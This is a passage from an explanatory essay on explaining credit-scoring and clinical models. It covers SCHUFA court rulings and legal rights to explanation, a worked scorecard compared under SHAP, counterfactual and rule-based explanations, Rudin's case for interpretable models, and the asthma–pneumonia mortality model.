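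However, the judges made the harm much easier to prove. Pfitzer reports that a claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision about a contract followed soon after. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. Six higher regional courts had required more from claimants. SCHUFA's side also argued that banks have a legal duty to check creditworthiness themselves, but the judges replied that this duty doesn't show how much weight a score has in practice.

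Timing is weak evidence that the score caused a refusal, and the bank may well have refused for unrelated reasons. But under a stricter test, customers would usually lose because only the bank or SCHUFA could supply the evidence they needed.

### What SCHUFA has to explain

If a score did count as the decision, the 2023 letter was not enough. According to Pfitzer's account of the judgment, SCHUFA must do more than list the kinds of data it used with a mark between "++" and "–" beside each. It must explain its criteria for those marks and how it weighs the kinds of data against one another. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores for the same person. Following the Court of Justice, the judges did not require a complex formula or an account of every step.

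SCHUFA had objected that such explanations would reveal a business secret, but the judges rejected this as a general objection. If the company claims secrecy, a court or the data protection authority must weigh that claim against the person's interest. This is a considerable change from 2014, when the same court, applying an older German law, protected the score formula, the weights and the formation of comparison groups as business secrets (Blasek, 2025).

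The Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to explain the "Aussagekraft" of the man's score, roughly how much anyone can learn about him from it. In the new ruling, the federal judges found the word too vague and added that the GDPR gives no right to information about whether a scoring model is scientifically sound. A customer may therefore learn that missed payments counted heavily without learning how often people with the same score actually fail to pay.

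Hubrig welcomes the rule about proof but calls the rest of the ruling a fateful turn, because people can find out how the scoring works only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. The judges' reading follows from the purpose that the Court of Justice emphasized, since there is no decision to contest before a refusal. But the Court of Justice also said that the general right of access exists so that people can check whether a company is processing their data lawfully, and they have that interest even before a refusal. The GDPR grants information about the logic "at least in those cases" where Article 22 applies, and this wording could support a broader right.

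People can also seek an explanation through the regulator. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Hesse's data protection commissioner must use its supervisory powers to make SCHUFA meet its duty to explain a score. This is less work for the individual than suing, but it depends on the regulator being willing to act.

### A score that people can add up

The four cases concerned letters about SCHUFA's old scores. On 17 March 2026 the company launched a new score, which it calls "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks". It ranges from 100 to 999 points and is based on twelve criteria. For the first time, consumers see the same number as the companies that ask about them. Previously, they saw a base score that banks never received.

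Each criterion in the new SCHUFA score earns points, which add up to the score, according to the consumer finance guide Biallo (2026). *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) adds that people can see the criteria and calculate their own result. That makes the new score an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can follow its calculation directly. Someone with the list of points can see what each criterion contributed and work out how the total would change if one entry were different. Such a list seems to supply much of what the federal judges found missing from the letters of 2023.

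For its industry scores, by contrast, SCHUFA describes groups of data, such as previous payment defaults and use of credit, and says it assigns people to statistical groups with similar records. A reader learns what kinds of information matter but cannot calculate anything from the description.

According to SCHUFA, the new score does not use age, origin, sex or name. The old data types included date of birth and gender, although the parties in the four cases disputed how far each type affected the scores. Leaving out age doesn't entirely remove its influence. Young adults, for instance, will tend to do worse on a criterion that rewards a long credit history.

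Even a complete list of points explains only why the model gave this score, not why a criterion earns the points it does or where a particular bank sets its threshold. Between March and May 2026 vzbv collected complaints about the new score, including some from people whose scores had fallen although they had not changed their behaviour. A change of model can lower a score even when the person's record stays the same. Those customers needed to know why SCHUFA had redesigned the score as it did, which adding up their points would not have explained.

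### Four rules and what they cover

Other laws give people who are refused credit a right to reasons, and they differ in what has to be explained and by whom.

| Rule | Who must explain | What they must explain | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be a credit bureau | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | On request, if a fully automated decision significantly affects the person |
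| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The assessment of creditworthiness, including the logic of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | On request, if the assessment involves automated processing |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The role of the AI system in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision | On request, after a harmful decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems |
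| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The principal reasons for the refusal | After a refusal of credit, automated or not |

The GDPR right mainly covers the model's score, which is the first of the questions the bank's applicant might be asking. The German judgments extend the right to how the model weighs different kinds of data, which is partly a question about the model as a whole.

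The Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers more of the process that leads to a refusal. The lender has to explain its own assessment and what the automated part contributed to the decision. This applies even when a loan officer is involved, because the assessment need only be partly automated. The consumer can also give their own view and ask for a review. Member states should have written the directive into national law by November 2025, but the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) shows that a German parliamentary committee was still reporting on the bill in April 2026. The directive would probably not have helped CK, since she wanted a phone contract and not a loan.

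Article 86 of the AI Act is more about the operational system than the model. A bank would have to tell the applicant what part the score played in the decision, alongside the bank's other rules and its staff. The article does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right, so it may matter little for credit. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this type, including credit scoring, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But the right depends on the high-risk category, and it is unlikely to be of much use before the rules for that category take effect.

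In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns someone down to give the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for these reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough, so a bank could not answer its applicant with "you scored above 0.5". It would have to name the missed payments. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator stated that lenders using complex algorithms had the same duty, though the duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation.

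The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to identify the reasons for a refusal by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. These two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose nearly everyone who just passed has little card debt, while applicants in general have a lot. A lender using the first comparison would give card debt as a reason for refusing an applicant with an average amount of it, but a lender using the second might not.

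The American notice also gives less detail than the German judges require. Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Such a list resembles SCHUFA's 2023 table, which the Federal Court of Justice found inadequate. But the American applicant doesn't have to prove that a score was decisive, and the lender must provide the notice without waiting for a lawsuit.

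None of the four rules clearly entitles an applicant to know why the developers chose to predict default or whose records they used to train the model. The rules also don't require the lender to show that the refusal was right.

### Whether law needs explanations at all

Górski thinks the last of these matters most. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that law needs justification, not technical explanation, and proposes "justifiable AI" as the aim. This argument has considerable merit. Lawyers test a judge's decision by its written reasons, much as the public in Zerilli's example tests the council's. The court's refusal to accept a formula in CK's case also suggests that a model's inner workings are of little use to the person affected.

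The Court of Justice asked for the procedure "actually applied". Without this requirement, a company could defend a decision other than the one it had made. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting described a calculation that made her look creditworthy, which did not explain the profile behind the refusal. If the company had been asked only for a justification, it could have given a respectable one, perhaps the need to protect phone companies from unpaid bills, and CK could not have found out whether that was why she was refused. If the profile in fact marked her down for her address or her sex, a good general reason for checking credit would not have made that lawful.

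A defender of Górski could answer that this calls for inspection by a court or regulator, not an explanation to every customer. CK's experience makes that less convincing, because the city of Vienna had accepted the company's account as sufficient and she had to go back to court herself. An inspector would also need more than the model's calculation to judge whether a refusal was justified. They would have to know how well the score predicts who will pay, and the German judges found no right to that information under the GDPR.

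## One loan refusal explained by four methods

Suppose the bank replaces its one-rule model with a scorecard that uses three features:

score = 300 + 4 × income (thousands of euros) + 10 × years at address − 60 × missed payments

Unlike the default scores in the earlier examples, a high score here is good, and the bank approves anyone with at least 450 points. One applicant earns €30,000, has lived at the same address for two years and missed one payment last year. This applicant scores 380, so the bank refuses the loan. Researchers developed most explanation methods for models too large to read, but this model is small enough for anyone to check what each method provides.

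### The full calculation

The bank can show its working: 300 + 120 + 20 − 60 = 380. The applicant can compare each entry with their own records and repeat the sum. If the bank had recorded the missed payment by mistake, the applicant would notice.

The sum is less useful to an applicant who wants to know what counted against them. Income contributed 120 points, more than any other feature, yet €30,000 may be a low income among this bank's applicants. Every income adds points, so the applicant would have to compare theirs with someone else's to tell whether it was low.

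### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

A *feature attribution* divides one output into amounts credited to each feature. The amounts depend on a *baseline*, the case or population used for comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the main methods and concludes that none is free of assumptions. All of them need a baseline, even if their users never state one.

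The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the gains of a group among its members. A method called SHAP applies the idea to models, with features in place of group members. It starts from the baseline, switches the values to the applicant's one feature at a time, and records how much the score changes at each switch. Because a change can depend on what has already been switched, SHAP averages over all possible orders. The amount credited to feature j is

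φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

In this formula, d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set J of features that excludes j. The term v(J) is the average score when the features in J have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in J come before j. The amounts for all the features always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

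On the scorecard, an extra €1,000 of income adds four points whatever the other entries are. The order therefore makes no difference, and the formula shrinks to

φⱼ = weight × (applicant's value − baseline value)

The table applies it with two baselines, the average applicant (who scores 490) and a typical approved applicant (who scores 540).

| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Points credited | Typical approved applicant | Points credited |
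|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€000) | 30 | 40 | −40 | 50 | −80 |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | −40 | 4 | −20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −30 | 0 | −60 |
| Total | | | −110 | | −160 |

With the average applicant as the baseline, income and address tie for first and the missed payment comes last. With the approved applicant as the baseline, income is well ahead, the missed payment is second and the address comes last. Both rankings are correct, since 490 − 110 and 540 − 160 both equal 380. A bank that would rather discuss missed payments than addresses could therefore choose the approved applicant as its baseline without saying anything false.

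Averaging over orders matters when features interact. Suppose the scorecard also took 30 points from anyone who had both missed a payment and lived at their address for less than three years. SHAP starts from the approved applicant's values, so the deduction appears only when it switches the second of these two features. Each feature is switched second in half of the orders, so each gets an average of −15 points from this rule. The deduction comes from the combination, and splitting it equally is a convention of the method.

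The bank must also choose how to treat a feature as absent. If it leaves out the applicant's income, it can fill the gap with the average income of all applicants or of people with similar records. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches give the same result only if the features are statistically independent, which income and missed payments rarely are.

### Changes that would have led to approval

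The applicant is 70 points short. With everything else unchanged, either an income of €47,500 or nine years at the address would have been enough. Removing the missed payment alone would have given a score of 440, which is still too low. Without the missed payment, one more year at the address or another €2,500 of income would have been enough.

These are counterfactual explanations, the kind the Court of Justice thought might be enough in CK's case. Researchers often look for the smallest change that reverses the outcome, but which change is smallest depends on how they compare euros with years. Seven more years at the address is a smaller change than €17,500 more income if a year counts as much as €1,000, but a larger one if a year counts as much as €5,000.

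The missed payment shows why nobody should read an attribution as advice. With the approved applicant as the baseline, it lowered the score by 60 points and was the second most important feature. Yet an applicant who only had it removed from the record would still be refused.

### A rule that was enough for refusal

The bank could also give a rule that covers the applicant: it refuses everyone with at least one missed payment, an income of €30,000 or less and no more than eight years at their address. The highest score such a person can get is 300 + 120 + 80 − 60 = 440, so the rule has no exceptions.

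For opaque models, a method called anchors searches for rules of this kind. It rates each rule by its *precision*, the share of people covered by the rule who get the applicant's outcome, and its *coverage*, the share of the population it applies to. The bank's rule has a precision of 100 percent.

Another such rule is that the bank refuses everyone with an income of €30,000 or less and no more than two years at their address, whether or not they have missed a payment, because the best score they can get is again 440. An applicant told only the rule with three conditions might wrongly think that the missed payment was necessary for the refusal.

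All four explanations are true, but they answer different questions. The calculation shows how the bank arrived at 380. The attributions explain why this applicant scored lower than the baseline, which serves as Lipton's foil. The counterfactuals identify what would have led to approval, and the rule identifies facts that were enough for refusal.

None of the four methods explains why the threshold is 450. The calculation and the attributions do not use the threshold, and the counterfactuals and rules use it without justifying it. With a threshold of 375, the applicant would have got the loan with the same score. To explain the threshold, the bank would have to describe how much risk it was willing to accept and who decided that. It would also need to explain separately why a missed payment lowers the score by 60 points rather than 20.

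### Models that nobody can read

If the bank replaced the scorecard with a large neural network, it could still print the full calculation, but no applicant could use the printout. The bank could still produce attributions, counterfactuals and rules with *post-hoc explanation* methods, which are separate procedures applied to a model after training. Many of these methods only require running the model on made-up inputs.

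LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, is one of the most widely used methods. It creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and records the network's score for each. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to these scores, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the original, and presents the weights as the explanation. On the scorecard, LIME would recover the weights 4, 10 and −60, because the scorecard is already a weighted sum.

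Most networks are not linear, so the weights depend on how far the altered copies differ from the original. For example, a network might add eight points per €1,000 of income up to €35,000 and nothing above that. Copies with incomes between €28,000 and €32,000 would then give income a weight of eight, while copies with incomes between €20,000 and €60,000 would give it a much smaller weight.

A weighted sum also can't represent features that matter only in combination. *Explaining Explanations in AI* illustrates this with someone who believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Learning that it had three wings would not change their mind, because a bee can lose a wing, but two wings might suggest a fly. They would call it a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings. No single weight for legs, or for wings, describes this way of judging.

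Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites tests of how well such approximations match the model they are meant to explain. The best attribution method approached 85 percent agreement with the model, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan also cites other researchers who hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP.

### What an explanation rules out

An applicant who knows that the scorecard's score is a weighted sum, and who knows the average applicant's values, can work out the entire model from a single explanation. An attribution of −40 for an income €10,000 below average means that the weight is four points per €1,000. The other two attributions give the other two weights in the same way, and the score of 380 then fixes the starting value at 300. An applicant who didn't know the model's form could not make any of these deductions.

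Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, have turned this contrast into a set of theorems. Let F be the collection of all models that the applicant considers possible. Once the applicant knows their score, only the models that give this score remain, and these make up F_predict. The explanation then leaves only the models that would also have produced the same explanation, F_explain. Now draw a random sample S of other people. The explanation is *informative* if, for large enough samples,

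Pr( F_explain restricted to S ⊊ F_predict restricted to S ) > 0

The explanation must have some chance of ruling out at least one previously possible pattern of scores for those other people. This is a weak requirement, but common methods fail to meet it when the applicant can't assume that the model is simple.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
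|---|---|---|
| Gradient (how fast the score changes with each feature) | Any smooth function, even with a limit on its steepness | A smooth function with limits on its steepness and on how fast the steepness changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree up to a known depth |
| Rule with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree up to a known depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A decision tree up to a known depth |

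(A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and its depth is the largest number of questions on any path.)

SHAP fails here because the attributions for one applicant depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who match the applicant exactly in at least one feature. If features vary continuously, a random sample will contain no such people. A deep enough tree can then assign any scores to the people in the sample without changing the applicant's attributions. The same is true for any finite number of explanations, so collecting them from a thousand customers would not help.

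An ordinary counterfactual gives the outcome for one imaginary person. If nine years at the address would have led to approval, nine years and a month might still lead to refusal, unless there is a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change. The closest possible counterfactual also guarantees that anyone nearer to the applicant would have been refused. It is informative for decision trees of any depth, as is a rule without exceptions. In practice, however, software finds counterfactuals by a search that doesn't guarantee the closest one.

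The theorems have limits that matter for the bank. They assume continuous features, but missed payments are counted in whole numbers, and thousands of customers have missed exactly one. They also allow for models that ordinary training would not produce. The definition considers only whether an explanation makes some models impossible, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could show that some are improbable. They also accept that uninformative explanations can help people explore data or find faults in code.

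A bank could deal with much of the problem by giving the applicant the missing information. For instance, it might guarantee to approve anyone with at most one missed payment, an income of at least €30,000 and at least nine years at their address. This guarantee holds for the scorecard because such a person scores at least 450, but for a network the bank would have to prove that it holds.

### Same answer, different reasons

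Suppose the bank had also developed a rival scorecard that was just as accurate:

score = 320 + 5 × income + 5 × years at address − 100 × missed payments

It also gives the applicant 380. But the attributions, measured against the average applicant, are now −50 for income, −20 for the address and −50 for the missed payment, so the address has dropped from joint first to last. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

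Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this happens across 24 datasets and five types of model. Four of the model types use decision trees, and the fifth, logistic regression, uses a weighted sum like the scorecard's. For the cases where all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer, about 68 percent of the total, the study compared SHAP's feature rankings between each pair of models. A score of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4 percent scored below 0.5. Pairs of tree models averaged 0.676, while pairs of a tree model and logistic regression averaged 0.415.

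The differences often affected the features people would care about most. In census data on income, the study took 200 people whom logistic regression and XGBoost, a tree model, classified identically. The two models' top three features differed for 99.5 percent of them. XGBoost's were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor checking for sex discrimination would have flagged the logistic regression model but not XGBoost.

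The study attributes the disagreement to model type, because trees can represent combinations of features and weighted sums can't. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Logistic regression was slightly less accurate than the other models (averaging 79.2 percent, against about 82), and two models that both output "refuse" can still give quite different scores. When the study repeated the test with LIME on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The study also found perfect agreement between XGBoost models trained with different random seeds and concluded that the disagreement was not due to chance. But XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, so the study was probably comparing identical models.

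Chance does matter for neural networks. In the same study, 34.4 percent of comparisons between networks of the same type fell below 0.5. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained sets of 100 networks that differed in only one random element, such as their starting weights or the order of the training examples. Networks with nearly the same accuracy could put an input in the same class and still have different top features. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally caused the most disagreement. Apicella and colleagues warn that differing attributions do not prove that two networks work differently internally.

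The attribution methods may cause some of the trouble, because they disagree even about a single model. In work cited by Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. When two methods explained the same prediction by the same model, the agreement between their rankings was typically below 0.5.

When the attributions for two models differ, each may be correct about its own model. The applicant needs the one for the model that the bank used. The difference becomes a problem when somebody treats an attribution as a fact about borrowers, or when the bank exploits the difference. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), whoever supplies such explanations can choose convenient ones in many ways that are undetectable. A bank with several equally accurate models could use the one whose attributions are least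 embarrassing.

Equally accurate models can also disagree about the outcome itself, so whether a person gets a loan can depend on which model the bank happened to pick. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes correcting the models where they conflict, then condensing the result into a single interpretable model.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

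Cynthia Rudin has long argued that people should not use opaque models for important decisions when a readable one would do as well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) disputes the usual defence of opaque models, that they predict better. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent in performance. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions considerably.

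Another of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules did equally well on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

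A computer produced that list by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem, which is one reason developers often prefer opaque models. The bank's scorecard is a scoring system with a few whole-number weights, another type of model that Rudin recommends. People have drawn up such systems by hand since the 1920s.

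Rudin's other main argument is that explanations can be unfaithful to the model. An explanation that agrees with a model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Even where the two agree, the explanation may hide what the model uses, as the missed-payments rule hid the postcodes. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Other explanations leave out too much. In one example, a map of the image regions that supported the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

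Rudin also objects to counterfactuals, because the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for a particular person, and the bank doesn't know which change is easiest. A related objection is that people can't combine an opaque score with facts the model lacks. If the applicant has just started a job that pays €5,000 more, a loan officer with the scorecard can add 20 points, but an officer with a network's score would have to guess how much to adjust it.

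Rudin suggests a legal ban on opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing effort, that companies would find it harder to profit from them, and that too broad a ban could keep useful products off the market.

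### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tabular data. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but maintains that developers can build some interpretability into those models too. Even on tabular data, the three-point gap between logistic regression and the tree models in Thackshanaramana B's study suggests that the difference isn't always negligible. Rudin could answer that the study used default settings, without the careful data preparation that the argument depends on.

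The fidelity argument has drawn more philosophical replies. Like Páez, Sullivan thinks an explanation can be useful without being strictly true, but some simplifications mislead. A Dutch health institute once simplified a model of nitrogen pollution by assuming that deposits from roads spread only five kilometres. Deposits from farms could travel much farther in the model, so it overestimated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later dropped the assumption. Sullivan considers a simplification acceptable if it distorts only things that make no difference to the result. The leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail this test when Sullivan applies it, so the reply supports the idea of post-hoc explanation more than the existing tools.

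*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites the practical benefits of such explanations. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when it highlighted the relevant parts of the image. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Wang and Yin found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. But the evidence is mixed, as Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge. Other studies found that explanations made people defer to machines more, or perform worse than they did with no explanation. One found that post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

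*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers Rudin more directly. It argues that explanations of single cases can reveal details that a description of the whole model would miss, and that researchers should test such explanations and state their limits instead of abandoning them.

The informativeness theorems partly support Rudin, since they imply that the common methods work reliably only on models that are already simple in some respect. But a model can be simple in this way without being readable. A network whose output never changes abruptly could satisfy the conditions for informative gradients and still contain millions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

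Even with a readable model like the bank's scorecard, people could add up the points without learning why the bank chose them, as with SCHUFA's new score. Rudin still seems right that lenders should start with a readable model. Loan data come in tables with meaningful columns, and it is reasonable to expect a bank that claims to need an opaque model to show how much accuracy it would lose without one.

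### Do more correct explanations help people?

Both sides of this argument tend to assume that people understand a model better when its explanations are more correct. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Participants saw jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether a certain stretch of each curve contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys of similar size elsewhere made that stretch hard to find by eye. A coloured band marked the part of the curve that had supposedly determined the AI's answer.

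Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. In one group the band covered the decisive stretch completely, and in the others it was shifted so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped that stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves without feedback, a task on which guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Correctness of the explanation | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could state the AI's rule |
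|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70 and 55 percent correctness than at 100. There was no meaningful difference between 70 and 55 percent, perhaps because performance at 70 was already close to guessing. The comparison between 100 and 85 percent, which matters most for choosing between two fairly good methods, was inconclusive because the data were consistent with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 percentage points.

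The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did little better than chance. At 70 and 55 percent correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could state the AI's rule, so being able to predict a system, Páez's preferred kind of test, did not guarantee being able to say how it worked.

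These results support Rudin's view that fidelity matters, but they don't test Rudin's example of an explanation that is right for nine people in ten. In that example, most explanations are correct and a few are entirely wrong, whereas every band in the 85 percent group was slightly off. The task was also deliberately abstract, but a loan applicant has some idea why missed payments might matter. Since every group received explanations, the study can't show whether the poor ones were worse than none.

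Participants were bad at noticing when an explanation had not helped them. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When explanations were only 55 percent correct and predictions were close to guesswork, 37 percent still agreed. A bank would therefore learn very little about the correctness of its explanations by asking customers if they were clear.

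## Two hospital models whose data and targets explain their errors

An explanation can match a model perfectly and still mislead people about the world. This happened with two American hospital models, one that predicted deaths from pneumonia and one that selected patients for extra care. Both predicted their targets well. Their errors came from the records and the choice of target, so studying the models alone could not have explained them.

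### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped that hospitals could then treat more low-risk patients at home, which would cost less and usually be more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. Clinical experts chose 46 features, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The target was death in hospital within 60 days, which happened to about 11 percent of the patients.

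The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team decided they were too risky to use on patients. A less accurate method had produced a readable rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals had probably admitted most patients with asthma immediately, perhaps straight to intensive care, and the treatment had worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

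The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, but worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. For instance, if pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might rate them as low-risk and recommend sending them home. The team used logistic regression instead, because anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

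Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), returned to the same records with a type of model that was both accurate and readable. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a starting value, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the amount that feature j adds or subtracts. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is 0 when death and survival are equally likely and about −2.2 when the risk of death is 10 percent. The bank's scorecard had the same structure, except that each of its curves was a straight line. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age stays flat until 50, rises slowly until 66 and then climbs steeply until 90. Caruana and colleagues also added terms for 10 pairs of features, such as age and cancer.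 The complete model has 56 charts, few enough for a doctor to look through.

The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | AUC on the pneumonia test data |
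|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a sequence of small models, each correcting the last) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but for these records they support Rudin's claim that a readable model does not have to be less accurate. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the additive model came close to them too.

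The chart for asthma again showed a lower predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The absence of a certain blood test lowered it too, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. None of the 46 features recorded a treatment, yet several charts seemed to reflect doctors' decisions.

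### Explaining the model and explaining the world

"Asthma lowered this patient's score" is a true statement about the model. If someone changes the asthma entry from yes to no and nothing else, the predicted risk rises, so the statement passes Woodward's test. It misleads a doctor who takes it to mean that asthma protected the patient or that the patient would be safe at home.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that "explanation" in XAI generally refers to how a model works rather than how the world works. A readable model makes it easy to confuse the two, because its charts look like medical findings. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading these charts as evidence of cause and effect. If they added or removed features and retrained the model, some of the curves for the other features would change, even though pneumonia itself had not.

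*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) describes the asthma pattern as a correct answer to the wrong question. The model estimated patients' chances of surviving with the usual hospital care, but doctors deciding whether to admit someone want to know that person's chances of surviving at home. The 1997 team assumed that the two would be similar for low-risk patients, and said that researchers would have to validate any use of the models for home treatment, preferably in randomised trials.

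Caruana and colleagues suggested deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how a physician and several researchers deleted the term on a video call, using software for editing such models. Asthma then had no effect on the predicted risk. They called this a conservative change, since asthma arguably ought to raise the risk, and said it would take further experiments to find out whether the model needed more adjustment.

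Lasko and colleagues object that the model still predicts the wrong quantity after the term is edited. This seems right, because every other curve also describes hospitalized patients, including the curves that look medically sensible. For example, high fever raises the predicted risk, but the records cannot show how much more dangerous the fever would be at home. Deleting the asthma term makes the model safer, but it replaces a number that is wrong for this purpose with one that nobody has measured.

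Whether the term is an error depends on the operational system. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. A health insurer forecasting deaths under the usual care has good reason to keep the asthma pattern.

The intensive-care explanation is less certain than many retellings suggest. It came from doctors' knowledge of how hospitals usually treat such patients, and nobody could test it because the data didn't record treatments. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a 2021 study of people in intensive care with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma died at a lower rate than those without asthma (a hazard ratio of 0.65, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.97). Because all the patients were in intensive care, admission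 can't be the whole reason for that difference. However, the study was of sepsis rather than pneumonia, and some unmeasured difference between the patients could also account for the result.

So intensive care may only partly explain the asthma pattern. The case against using the model to send people home is stronger. The training records included no one treated only at home, which is a problem regardless of why patients with asthma survived.

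### Predicting cost to find the sick

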